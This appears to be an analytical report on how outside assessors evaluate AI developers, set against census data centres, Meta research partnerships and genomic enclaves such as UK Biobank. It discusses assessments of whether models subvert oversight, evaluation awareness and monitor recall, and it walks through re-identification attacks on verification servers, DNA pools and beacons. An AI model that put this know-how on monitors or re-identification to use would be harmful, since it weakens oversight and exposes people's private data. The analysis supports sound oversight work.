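| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Selected unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training changes, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
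| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and test attempts, monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Nothing about internal-only models, and possible redactions elsewhere |
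| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Training runs, studied through the model's internals | Model internals | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of OpenAI's terms for Apollo, Goodfire and METR. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for another assessment of its monitors.

The assessments differ in length. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Anthropic has also admitted six METR staff and pledged ongoing access. Transluce has six weeks from early December, or 30 working days minus any holidays. That is more than the 20 business days in the EU Code of Practice, but Transluce has to learn how an unfamiliar company tests its models before it can judge the tests. Transluce plans a more complete assessment in early 2027.

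*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's review in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought and will work with at least one internal-only model, but they can't publish results about internal-only models. If they found that OpenAI's tests miss a kind of deception that appears only in an internal-only model, they could report it to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but not to the public.

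Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety check during a training run. Apollo could look for the missing check in the run's records and publish what it found. If the records were inconclusive, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for a statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the engineer's remark. This rule protects OpenAI from published rumours, but it also lets the company decide whether Apollo can publish evidence that exists only in people's memories.

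The redaction terms also leave room for dispute. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's published conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The acceleration assessment shows how much a company can remove without vetoing a conclusion. Apollo says OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But the most useful evidence of a problem may also be confidential, which would give OpenAI a permitted reason to ask for its removal.

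Companies can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants a chance to fix what outside assessors find before they publish. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but less so for a finding that should influence whether the company continues a training run, if the run might finish during the delay.

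Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and tokens. An unpaid evaluator still needs the company's cooperation for its next assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings.

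### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics say OpenAI has given its assessors much less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, calls the assessors' scopes "very narrow". She says that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx is concerned because employees are the people who tell outsiders what they have missed.

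Transluce describes its own pilot as "not comparable" to employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni had feared this outcome. A week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff, they wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise and worried that it would use their dismissal to justify giving outsiders narrower access. All three deny wrongdoing, so they have a stake in the dispute. But they also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and that request matters whatever the reasons for their dismissal. Employees who don't know what they may say are likely to say very little, even to an assessor whose approved list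 includes them.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can request company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

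The critics are right about the wording, since an employee doesn't normally need the company's approval for each colleague they talk to. OpenAI's reply partly answers the complaint about interviews, but an assessor who has to request a meeting must already know whom to ask for. The reply doesn't address the lack of Slack access.

How much this matters depends on what an assessor is trying to find out. Apollo will have training data, records of changes to training, and flagged behaviour from internal use, which bear directly on its claims about training and internal deployment. If a developer has stated a claim precisely, the right records may be enough to test it. Slack and unplanned conversations would be more useful for discovering problems that nobody thought to write a claim about.

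Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even the access Anthropic promised wouldn't be enough, because METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside. One member of METR's acceleration team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work. The comparison with bank supervisors is also weak, because METR's authority comes from Anthropic rather than from the law.

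METR said publicly in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic gave it more access in October. But both agreed at the time that the risk was very low, so the criticism didn't threaten a release or a training run. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded assessor's findings could set a company's work back by months.

### Access is not evidence

Even an evaluator with full access can publish a report that nobody else can check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions. They could also tell careful evaluators from those friendly to the company, and other companies could try the same safety methods on their own models.

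Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and she cites it as an example of what evaluators can achieve. METR publicly described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. She thinks an attentive reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. A reader of the acceleration assessment is much less able to interpret its findings, even though METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

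She also doubts that there is much to verify yet. She thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, so outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence. The review of Google DeepMind's case partly supports her, since the reviewers had to invent a definition of severe harm before they could examine the claim that the model wouldn't cause it. But that review also suggests that trying to verify a vague claim can be worthwhile, because it showed which terms Google DeepMind needed to define and which premise needed evidence. Apollo's claims about subversion are already specific enough that one clear attempt in the internal logs would refute the claim that no model has tried it.

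Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Repeatable tests would be particularly helpful when data is redacted. If METR can't publish a company's data, it might still publish its analysis code. A second evaluator with access to the same data could then run the code and report whether the result held, so the public would be relying on the word of two organisations instead of one.

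Disclosing the conditions of a review is a more modest step. Transluce says its final report will document them using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on minimum operating conditions. OpenAI can reject individual Transluce staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report its requests, OpenAI's decisions on them, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo has negotiated similar rights, and METR publishes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

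These disclosures make it harder for a developer to present a restricted review as a thorough one. Suppose an assessor finds no serious flaws in a company's alignment tests, but discloses that it asked for transcripts from the most recent training run and the company refused. Readers would know not to apply the finding to that run. They would also know which transcripts the next assessor should ask for, but they could not tell whether the company refused because the transcripts were commercially sensitive or because they were alarming.

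## Census research data centers

AI companies decide what their outside assessors may read and publish. US statistical agencies, which faced a similar problem much earlier, let outsiders study tax records, census returns and health surveys under strict rules. The agencies can't publish these records because they would identify people and businesses.

### Sworn researchers in controlled rooms

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs) are secure sites, run with universities and other research institutions, where approved researchers analyse confidential records. The Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* put their number at 37 in February 2026. A presentation from FCSM, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, counted 572 active projects in 2023, up from 176 in 2014, and more than 1,200 active researchers. A project goes through four stages:

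1. The researcher writes a proposal with the help of a centre's administrator. The Census Bureau has to approve it, and so does any other agency whose data the project would use.
2. Each researcher who needs the data applies for Special Sworn Status. According to the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, this involves fingerprinting, a background investigation and an oath of confidentiality that binds them for life, with legal penalties. They become, in effect, unpaid Census Bureau employees.
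3. The researcher works in a controlled environment. Virginia Tech's *Restricted Microdata Program* describes a centre at Georgetown University where 12 workstations connect to the FSRDC servers and a Census employee on site enforces the security rules. Researchers can use some datasets remotely.
4. Staff review the results before release. They hold back figures based on so few people that someone could be identified, and they require rounding.

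Getting access takes many months. *Accessing the data*, from the NWFSRDC at the University of Washington, gives about 12 weeks for the Census Bureau's review and another 12 for each additional agency, and that period starts again whenever a reviewer asks for revisions. The background check then takes two to three months for US citizens and four to six for others. An American whose project needs one extra agency would wait about eight months if nobody asked for changes. MRDC, the Michigan centre, tells applicants that proposals to use economic data typically take a year because the tax authority must also review them. If an AI assessor had to wait that long, the developer could replace its model several times in the meantime.

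The Census Bureau doesn't charge for its own data, but other agencies may. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* lists a minimum of $3,000 per project for data from the National Center for Health Statistics, which may also charge $1,800 for a sworn-status application. Host institutions can also charge access fees.

The usual complaints are about these barriers and the limits on what researchers can publish. The barriers also raise a question of fairness, since a well-funded professor near a centre can bear the delays and costs more easily than a student far away. Staff cuts may be making these problems worse. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) reports that federal statistical agencies have had substantially fewer staff since early 2025. In SSRS's *EMERGE Public Data User Survey Report* (2026), which covers users of federal data in general, many respondents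 had delayed, scaled back or cancelled projects because of disruptions.

### Running code on data the researcher never sees

FSRDC researchers see the real records, much as an embedded assessor reads a developer's logs. The Census Bureau also has an arrangement closer to remote execution, in which outsiders write code using synthetic data and the bureau runs it on the real data.

The SIPP Synthetic Beta is a synthetic version of a file that links a household survey, the Survey of Income and Program Participation, to tax and benefit records. The bureau's statisticians modelled how the variables in the real file relate to one another, then replaced the real values with random draws from the model. To create a person's earnings, for example, they would predict a figure from the person's other characteristics and add a random deviation of realistic size. The earnings, schooling and benefits of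 the invented people are related in roughly the way they are in the real file. The bureau judged the chance of linking a synthetic record to an actual person negligible.

The Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* describes how researchers can develop an analysis on synthetic data and have it validated on the confidential file. The bureau expects to approve most applications within five business days and judges them only on whether the synthetic file contains the variables the project needs. The researcher downloads that file and develops a program until it runs without errors. Census staff then run the program on the confidential file, review the output and email the approved results. Validation is free and can take as little as seven business days, but the bureau limits the amount of output per project. It strongly urges researchers not to publish results from the synthetic data alone.

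In *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, Stanley and Totty ran the same analyses on the synthetic and real files to test how far the synthetic one can be trusted. Of 94 regression estimates, 59 led to the same statistical conclusion. The synthetic data missed a real relationship in 31 cases, showed a false one in two, and got the direction wrong in two. Means, medians and other descriptive figures did better, with a median error of 8%. The synthetic file did worst when researchers merged in outside data that its makers hadn't modelled, and those results bore almost no relation to the real ones. Stanley and Totty work for the Census Bureau, which produced the file, but they published its failures in detail.

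An AI developer could offer a stand-in model for the same purpose, as OpenMined's first enclave trial did with GPT-2. An outsider could debug a deception probe on an open-weight model before the developer ran the code on its closed model. But the census results suggest that a stand-in will be a poor guide to anything its makers didn't build into it. If the closed model recognises tests and the stand-in doesn't, the outsider will learn nothing about the closed model's evaluation awareness until the code runs on it.

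Writing the code before seeing the real results also makes it harder to keep trying analyses until one gives a striking finding. Someone who tries 20 independent analyses on pure noise has a 64% chance of getting at least one result that is significant at the usual 5% level. If the agency will run only a few programs, the researcher has to choose them in advance. Stanley and Totty compare this to publishing an analysis plan before a study.

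The drawback is labour, since Census staff vetted the code by hand and programs often broke because of missing files or different software versions. Stanley and Totty think automation could help, but say the system as designed would be hard to expand to many more users. The bureau's economists have also made synthetic versions of business records. *The Creation and Use of the SIPP Synthetic Beta v7.0* cites their Synthetic Longitudinal Business Database, which Kinney, Reiter and colleagues described in 2011.

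### Verification servers

A verification server releases less information than a validation does. It runs the same analysis on the synthetic and real data and reports how closely the results agree, without releasing the real result. A researcher who estimates from the synthetic data that training raises wages by 6% might learn only that the real estimate is within two percentage points of that.

Even such answers can reveal a great deal about the real data if a user collects enough of them. Suppose the synthetic data give an average income of $60,000 for some group, and the server reports whether the real average is within any distance the user chooses. If the user knows that the gap is less than $32,768, they can ask whether it is less than half that, and keep halving the remaining range. After 15 answers they know the gap to the nearest dollar, which leaves only two possible averages. If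 they repeat this for the same group with one person removed, they can work out roughly what that person earns. Any released statistic can contribute to this kind of leak. A server can prevent it by fixing the distance, refusing small groups and limiting the number of questions. Stanley and Totty count this loss of privacy among the drawbacks of verification, along with the staff time and the queue.

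OpenAI assured METR that the company's internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. That assurance was much like one answer from a verification server, except that OpenAI did the comparison itself. With an agreed program, a fixed tolerance and attested hardware, an outsider could get the same small amount of information without having to trust the company. For example, an outsider who measured a monitor's recall on invented attacks could ask whether its recall on the developer's secret test set was within five points of that figure, and a yes would reveal almost nothing about the test set.

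### What a cascad certificate means

Readers of a study based on confidential data usually can't repeat it. In France, a nonprofit certification agency called cascad can repeat the study for them. Christophe Hurlin and Christophe Pérignon founded it in 2019, and it works with CASD, the French centre that gives researchers secure access to official microdata.

The researcher sends cascad the paper, the code and instructions. A cascad reviewer, accredited by the national committee on statistical secrecy, gets temporary access to a virtual machine that holds the code and the same confidential data. The reviewer reruns the code and compares every number in the tables and curve in the figures with the original. This machine is separate from the research environment, and *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* adds that it is sealed and archived afterwards.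 CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* gives a period of 15 to 30 days and a price of €500, plus €2,000 for the secure environment after a project's first certification. Cascad and CASD have certified more than 30 projects this way.

In a 2021 *Reproducibility Certificate*, cascad rated a finance paper RRR, "perfectly reproducible". This means that the paper's code, run on the paper's data, produces the paper's results. The rating doesn't cover whether the data are accurate, the method suits the question or the conclusion is true. In *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*, Pérignon separates this check entirely from judging a paper's scientific merit, and notes that the verifier isn't liable for damages if the research turns out not to be reproducible.

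Even this limited check catches many problems. When cascad tested the work of 168 research teams who had analysed the same 720 million financial transactions, rerunning their code exactly reproduced their results only 52% of the time. Earlier studies in economics and finance found rates as low as 14%, mainly because of bugs and missing code, data or information. There is little reason to expect AI developers' internal evaluations, which teams often run in a hurry before a release, to be much more reproducible.

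In safety-case terms, cascad authenticates a result. An equivalent body could rerun a developer's published evaluation on the developer's own machines, with access only for the duration of the work. This would catch a misreported score or a test run on the wrong checkpoint. In a talk, TRACE, a project on certifying how research is computed, notes that a certificate can leave readers unsure what the certifying service did, and proposes certifying the original run at the source so that nobody has to repeat it. Attested enclaves do something similar for AI evaluations.

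### When the host is under review

The Census Bureau designed its rules to protect the people in its records from researchers. It has little stake in whether a study finds that job training raises wages. An AI developer also has secrets to protect, but it is the subject of the study, and a bad finding could delay a product. If it had the bureau's powers to guard data, it could use them to influence the result.

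| What the host controls | Legitimate use | Possible misuse by a developer | What would help outsiders notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which projects to approve | Rejecting work that is infeasible or unlawful | Rejecting awkward questions | A public list of refusals, with reasons |
| What data or model to provide | Leaving out secrets | Leaving out bad cases, or providing a safer model | Comparison with a second source |
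| The system during the study | Routine maintenance | Temporarily strengthening the safeguards | A dated log of changes |
| Which results to release | Preventing leaks | Removing damaging findings | A reviewer who sees both versions |

A sworn researcher who leaks census records can be prosecuted, but the oath sets no penalty for a host that supplies incomplete data. Facebook, now part of Meta, has twice given academics data for research on its effects on society, and both projects had problems.

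### Half of Facebook's American users

In 2018, Facebook announced a plan to share data with academics studying misinformation through a research consortium, Social Science One. More than a year and a half later, researchers had received only a reduced version of the data, with "extremely limited" scientific value, according to a statement on the Social Science Research Council's website.

The fuller dataset recorded how often users viewed, clicked and shared web links that had at least 100 public shares. It left out about half of American users, those without a detectable political leaning, although Facebook had said it covered all of them. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported that researchers used the dataset for two years without knowing this.

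Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the dataset with figures that Facebook had published separately about popular content, which didn't match. He told Facebook, which confirmed the mistake in September 2021 and apologised. By then at least 110 researchers had received the data.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their analysis on the corrected data in an addendum to their study. Their main finding held, but fake news's share of clicks on links fell from 10% to 7%. The original paper had already included a figure of 7% from an independent sample by the research company Nielsen, filtered in the same way. The gap between the two figures was a sign of the error, but it could have had innocent causes, such as differences between phone and desktop use.

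The mistake made Facebook look worse than it was, which is fairly good evidence that nobody planned it. It also means that outsiders can't find missing data just by looking for results that make the host look good. Researchers couldn't tell from the dataset alone that half the users were missing. Someone reviewing an AI company's logs would have the same difficulty, and could use Giglietto's method by comparing the number of sessions in the logs with billing records or with totals the company had published for another purpose.

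### Sixty-three changes during an experiment

For the 2020 US election, Meta and a team of outside academics designed experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The academics had better terms than most AI assessors get now. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over the papers. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

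In one experiment, from 24 September to 23 December 2020, some users got a feed in reverse chronological order while others kept Facebook's algorithmic feed. The algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content, so the algorithm appeared to protect users from misinformation. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm around the election, some meant to demote untrustworthy news. The published study hadn't reported these changes, so readers could easily mistake a temporary version of the algorithm for the normal one.

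Press reports and a congressional investigation into the attack on the US Capitol had already made the emergency measures public. The critics noticed that the measures overlapped with the experiment. They then checked the effect in another Meta dataset, the collection of web links that had earlier been missing half its users. In that dataset, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

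If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and had been in force throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm's advantage would have been about 22% rather than 41%. That estimate overstates the correction, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election. Bagchi and colleagues also measured untrustworthiness differently from the original study, and a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of the changes' effect. They conclude only that the changes may account for a considerable part of the reported difference. *Science*, which had published the study, printed their criticism with an editorial on the problem.

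The academics had registered their plan in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. An AI developer could likewise tighten its filters or monitors partway through an assessment, for good reasons, and the assessor's result might then hold for only a few weeks. The assessor should ask for a dated list of every change to the model, safeguards and monitors during the study, and ask to be told if the developer later reverses any of them.

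### Independence by permission

Meta says the outside researchers in its 2020 US election research partnership had "full operational and intellectual independence". Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project for more than 500 hours, found the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". He told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics couldn't get the raw data on individual users, but could check code and watch Meta's staff run it on a shared screen.

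Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything else. One team asked for data on who follows whom and was refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all, since another team was working with a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. The episode is public only because the project had an observer. AI companies could also allow observers in their embedded assessments.

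Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its staff recommended starting with the experiments they thought least likely to show large effects. This was reasonable because these were the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed. But the first headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. An AI developer could shape first impressions in the same way by giving assessors access to its safest systems first.

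Researchers can answer some questions without the host's cooperation. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, discusses a study in which researchers reordered people's feeds without involving the platform. API tests give AI researchers similar freedom, with the limits already described. For questions that need internal data, the French arrangement suggests using a third party. CASD holds data from 378 sources and is separate from both the ministry that collected the data and the researcher whose paper is being checked. If a similar body ran outsiders' code on a developer's model and logs, the developer would no longer control the run or the release of results, but it would still choose what to deposit. The outsiders would therefore need a second source to check that the deposit was complete.

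## Genomic data enclaves

*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that someone who already has a person's genetic profile can use the averages from a pool of DNA to work out whether that person is in it. Geneticists once assumed that pooled DNA data, like the totals in census tables, usually revealed little about any one person. If everyone in the pool has a particular disease, finding a person in it also reveals that they have the disease.

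### Finding one person in a pool

The test uses SNPs, positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. Call the two versions at a position A and B. Everyone has two copies, so a person's share of A is 1, 0.5 or 0. For each SNP, the tester calculates:

D = |person − reference population| − |person − pool|

D is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. Four invented SNPs show how it works:

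| SNP | Person's share of A | Reference population | Pool | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.40 − 0.38 = +0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.20 − 0.19 = +0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 − 0.23 = −0.03 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.55 − 0.53 = +0.02 |

D averages 0.005, with a standard deviation of about 0.024. The tester divides the average by the standard deviation and multiplies by the square root of the number of SNPs, which gives a score of about 0.4. A score that high often occurs by chance, so the test is inconclusive with only four SNPs.

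A genotyping chip reads about 500,000 SNPs. Someone who supplied a thousandth of the DNA moves the pool's average by a thousandth of the gap between their own value and everyone else's. If that gap is typically 0.3, D averages 0.0003. With the same standard deviation, the score is 0.0003 × 707 / 0.024, or almost 9, and a score above 5 occurs by chance less than once in a million tries. The real score would be lower, because people tend to inherit neighbouring SNPs together, so the 500,000 are not independent. Even so, in laboratory mixtures of DNA from more than 200 people, Homer and colleagues could detect individuals who had supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA.

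The test needs a reference population with the same ancestry as the pool. Otherwise, it may detect shared ancestry instead of membership, much as a badly chosen comparison set misleads tests of a model's training data. It may also wrongly identify someone as a member when a close relative is in the pool. *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, a 2009 analysis, points out that Homer and colleagues had simulated their statistic but not derived its properties theoretically. By then the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, had already restricted access to pooled data in response to the 2008 paper.

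### Yes-or-no answers

Beacons were an attempt to share even less. A beacon is a server that tells a researcher only whether anyone in its dataset has a particular genetic variant. *Aftermath of Bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* (2017) counts 23 organisations in a network of beacons that started in mid-2015.

In the same year, Shringarpure and Bustamante showed that these answers could identify people too. *The Portuguese Beacon* (2026) explains that their test compares how likely a series of answers would be with and without the target's genome in the dataset. Raisaro and colleagues later improved the attack by asking about the target's rarest variants first.

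Suppose a beacon covers 1,000 people, who have 2,000 copies of the genome between them, and a variant appears on one copy in 10,000. The chance that at least one person in the dataset has it is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%, so a single yes is weak evidence that the target is in the dataset. But if the target has five such variants, all inherited independently, the beacon would return yes for all five by chance only about once in 5,000 times. A no for any of them would rule the target out, unless there was an error in reading the DNA.

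Researchers have proposed query limits as a defence, but a simple daily cap would do little when five questions are enough to re-identify someone. A better limit would track how much the answers have revealed about each person in the dataset and refuse questions that would push that total too high. Limits of any kind are still not universal, and *The Portuguese Beacon* names their absence as one reason re-identification remains possible.

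Another defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that including or leaving out one person makes little difference to an answer. *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* (2025) notes that researchers have applied it widely to genetic studies. Differential privacy also needs a limit on the total number of answers. If each answer can raise the odds that someone is in the dataset by up to 10%, 100 answers can raise them by a factor of almost 14,000.

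### Copies that nobody can recall

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. In 2012 it began letting approved researchers download the data, with names and other identifying details removed, under a contract to delete it when their project ended. According to a June report by its Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026), whole-genome data came to petabytes, which made downloads impractical. UK Biobank therefore set up the Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service where researchers could analyse the data without taking a copy. It opened to all approved researchers in September 2021, but they could still download most other kinds of data until 2024.

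By then, more than 4,000 projects had received copies. In April 2026, about 1,200 projects with downloaded data had yet to finish, and about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting theirs. Some researchers had also accidentally published participants' data on code-sharing sites along with their analysis code. AI developers have a similar reason to withhold weights. A contract can require deletion and allow audits, but an auditor can't be sure of finding every copy.

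Other large archives also have researchers analyse data on the archive's own platform. All of Us, a US programme, planned to cover about a million people, according to *A community effort to protect genomic data sharing, collaboration and outsourcing*. It has a cloud-based Researcher Workbench. Genomics England has a research environment where results are reviewed before they leave. Experts from both have advised UK Biobank on how to check what leaves its platform.

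### An exit without a check

In 2024 UK Biobank marked its own data files as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download files they had created because they needed their results for publication. The platform had no way to check whether these files contained participants' records, so UK Biobank relied on training and contracts to stop researchers from downloading the records. *Annex 4 UK Biobank*, a March 2026 document by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, remarks on the apparent lack of output checking.

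On 14 April an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings, one of which described records on all 500,000 participants. In two cases, the lead researchers said that somebody not registered on their project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank believes the people involved had altered the data and exported it from the platform. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

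UK Biobank had several controls, but none of them prevented the export or detected the listings. It vetted researchers, but the people who exported the data used borrowed accounts. The platform's provider looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes, a widely used set of principles covering data, projects, people, settings and outputs. To keep outputs safe, it reviewed researchers' publications, but such a review can't detect a file that someone sells instead of publishing.

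The participant codes in the data did help the investigators, because UK Biobank could match codes in a seller's screenshot to its own records and identify the project that had received them. This didn't always settle who was responsible. In one case the codes in a listing matched one hospital's project, but the dataset obtained from the seller had gone to a different project, and UK Biobank has no clear explanation. It also had to rely heavily on what the institutions told it. An AI developer could similarly put a different marker string in each assessor's transcripts, but a leaked marker would show only whose copy had leaked.

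The incident has led to new rules. In July, Britain's Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which gives guidance on giving approved users access to genomic data. The guidance focuses on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). Inoue argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* (2026) that reviewing researchers before they get access isn't enough, and that institutions should remain accountable for how people use the data afterwards.

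### The cost of checking every file

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and stopped every running analysis. It told researchers to expect access again in early May. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, later announced a phased reopening from September (Collins, 2026, in *UKB-RAP*), but researchers were still asking for news in mid-September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins wrote on 22 October that an outside security company had approved the platform, but that UK Biobank was waiting for permission from the government and the national bodies that control health data.

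The main difficulty is the number of users. UK Biobank estimates that checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It emailed 28,582 researchers about the closure, so 80 checkers would be about one for every 360 researchers. UK Biobank had described manual checks as costly and not failsafe even before the incident, in its February call for bids, *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026).

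| UK Biobank's arrangement | What may leave | Who checks it | Delay at the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads, 2012 to 2024 | Copies of participants' data | Nobody checks the copies; UK Biobank reviews publications | None |
| Platform, 2024 to April 2026 | Any file the researcher created | Nobody beforehand; the provider monitors downloads afterwards | None |
| First stage of reopening | No results | Not applicable | Until manual checks begin |
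| Second stage | Some results | Staff | Depends on limited capacity |
| Planned for 2027 | All legitimate results | Software, with people for unclear cases | Not yet known |

For comparison, the Census Bureau's validation service can take as little as seven business days.

UK Biobank's planned software will rate each file red, amber or green, and people will review the amber ones. Suppose researchers export 5,000 files a week and each takes half an hour to check. Checking them all would take about 68 people working 37 hours a week, but if only one file in ten is amber, seven people would be enough. The risk is that the software rates a bad file green. If a disguised file has a 5% chance of getting through, someone who can submit 50 different versions has a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

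A second component could help with this by giving each researcher a confidence score that affects how reviewers handle amber files. A string of rejected files could lower the score. But someone who borrows a colleague's account would start with that colleague's good score. An AI developer that rated its assessors this way could also hinder its critics, so the assessors would need to know the rules and be able to challenge a rating.

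Xtalks' *500000 UK Biobank records leaked and listed for sale on Alibaba* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, UK Biobank planned daily monitoring and limits on the size of exported files. A size limit would prevent people from exporting whole genomes, but one yes-or-no diagnosis for each of 500,000 people takes only about 63 kilobytes.

Small tables can leak information too. Suppose a table gives a total of 47 patients in three groups. Two groups contain 30 and 14 people, and the researcher has hidden the size of the third because it is so small. Anyone can subtract to find that it contains three people. UK Biobank therefore tells researchers to calculate totals without the hidden numbers, or from rounded ones. A checker who looks at each table separately would also miss leaks that appear only when someone compares two tables.

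Trained AI models are even harder to check. UK Biobank's committee thinks there is a reasonable prospect that a model trained on participants' data could reproduce some of it when prompted, and a reviewer can't tell whether it would by looking at the weights. A developer would face the same problem if outside researchers wanted to take a trained interpretability tool off its machines, because the tool is a file of numbers that might contain more than its description suggests.

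### Sending the code to several archives

Federated analysis leaves each dataset where it is stored. DataSHIELD, a system for this, sends the researcher's commands to each archive and returns only summaries. If a researcher wants the average blood pressure of patients in three hospitals, each hospital adds up its own patients' readings and returns the total and the number of patients. If the totals are 52,000 for 400 patients, 14,000 for 100 and 60,000 for 500, the overall average is 126,000 / 1,000, or 126.

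More complicated analyses take several rounds. To fit a regression, the researcher's computer sends every hospital the same starting estimates. Each hospital calculates how its own patients' data would change them and returns a few totals. The computer adds up the totals, updates the estimates and sends them out again, repeating this until the estimates stop changing. For standard regressions, the result is the same as if all the records had been in one file.

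The summaries still need limits. As with the verification servers described earlier, a researcher could learn about one patient by comparing the summaries of two groups that differ only by that patient. Both groups can be large, so refusing requests about very small groups doesn't prevent this. Each hospital would have to compare new requests with earlier ones.

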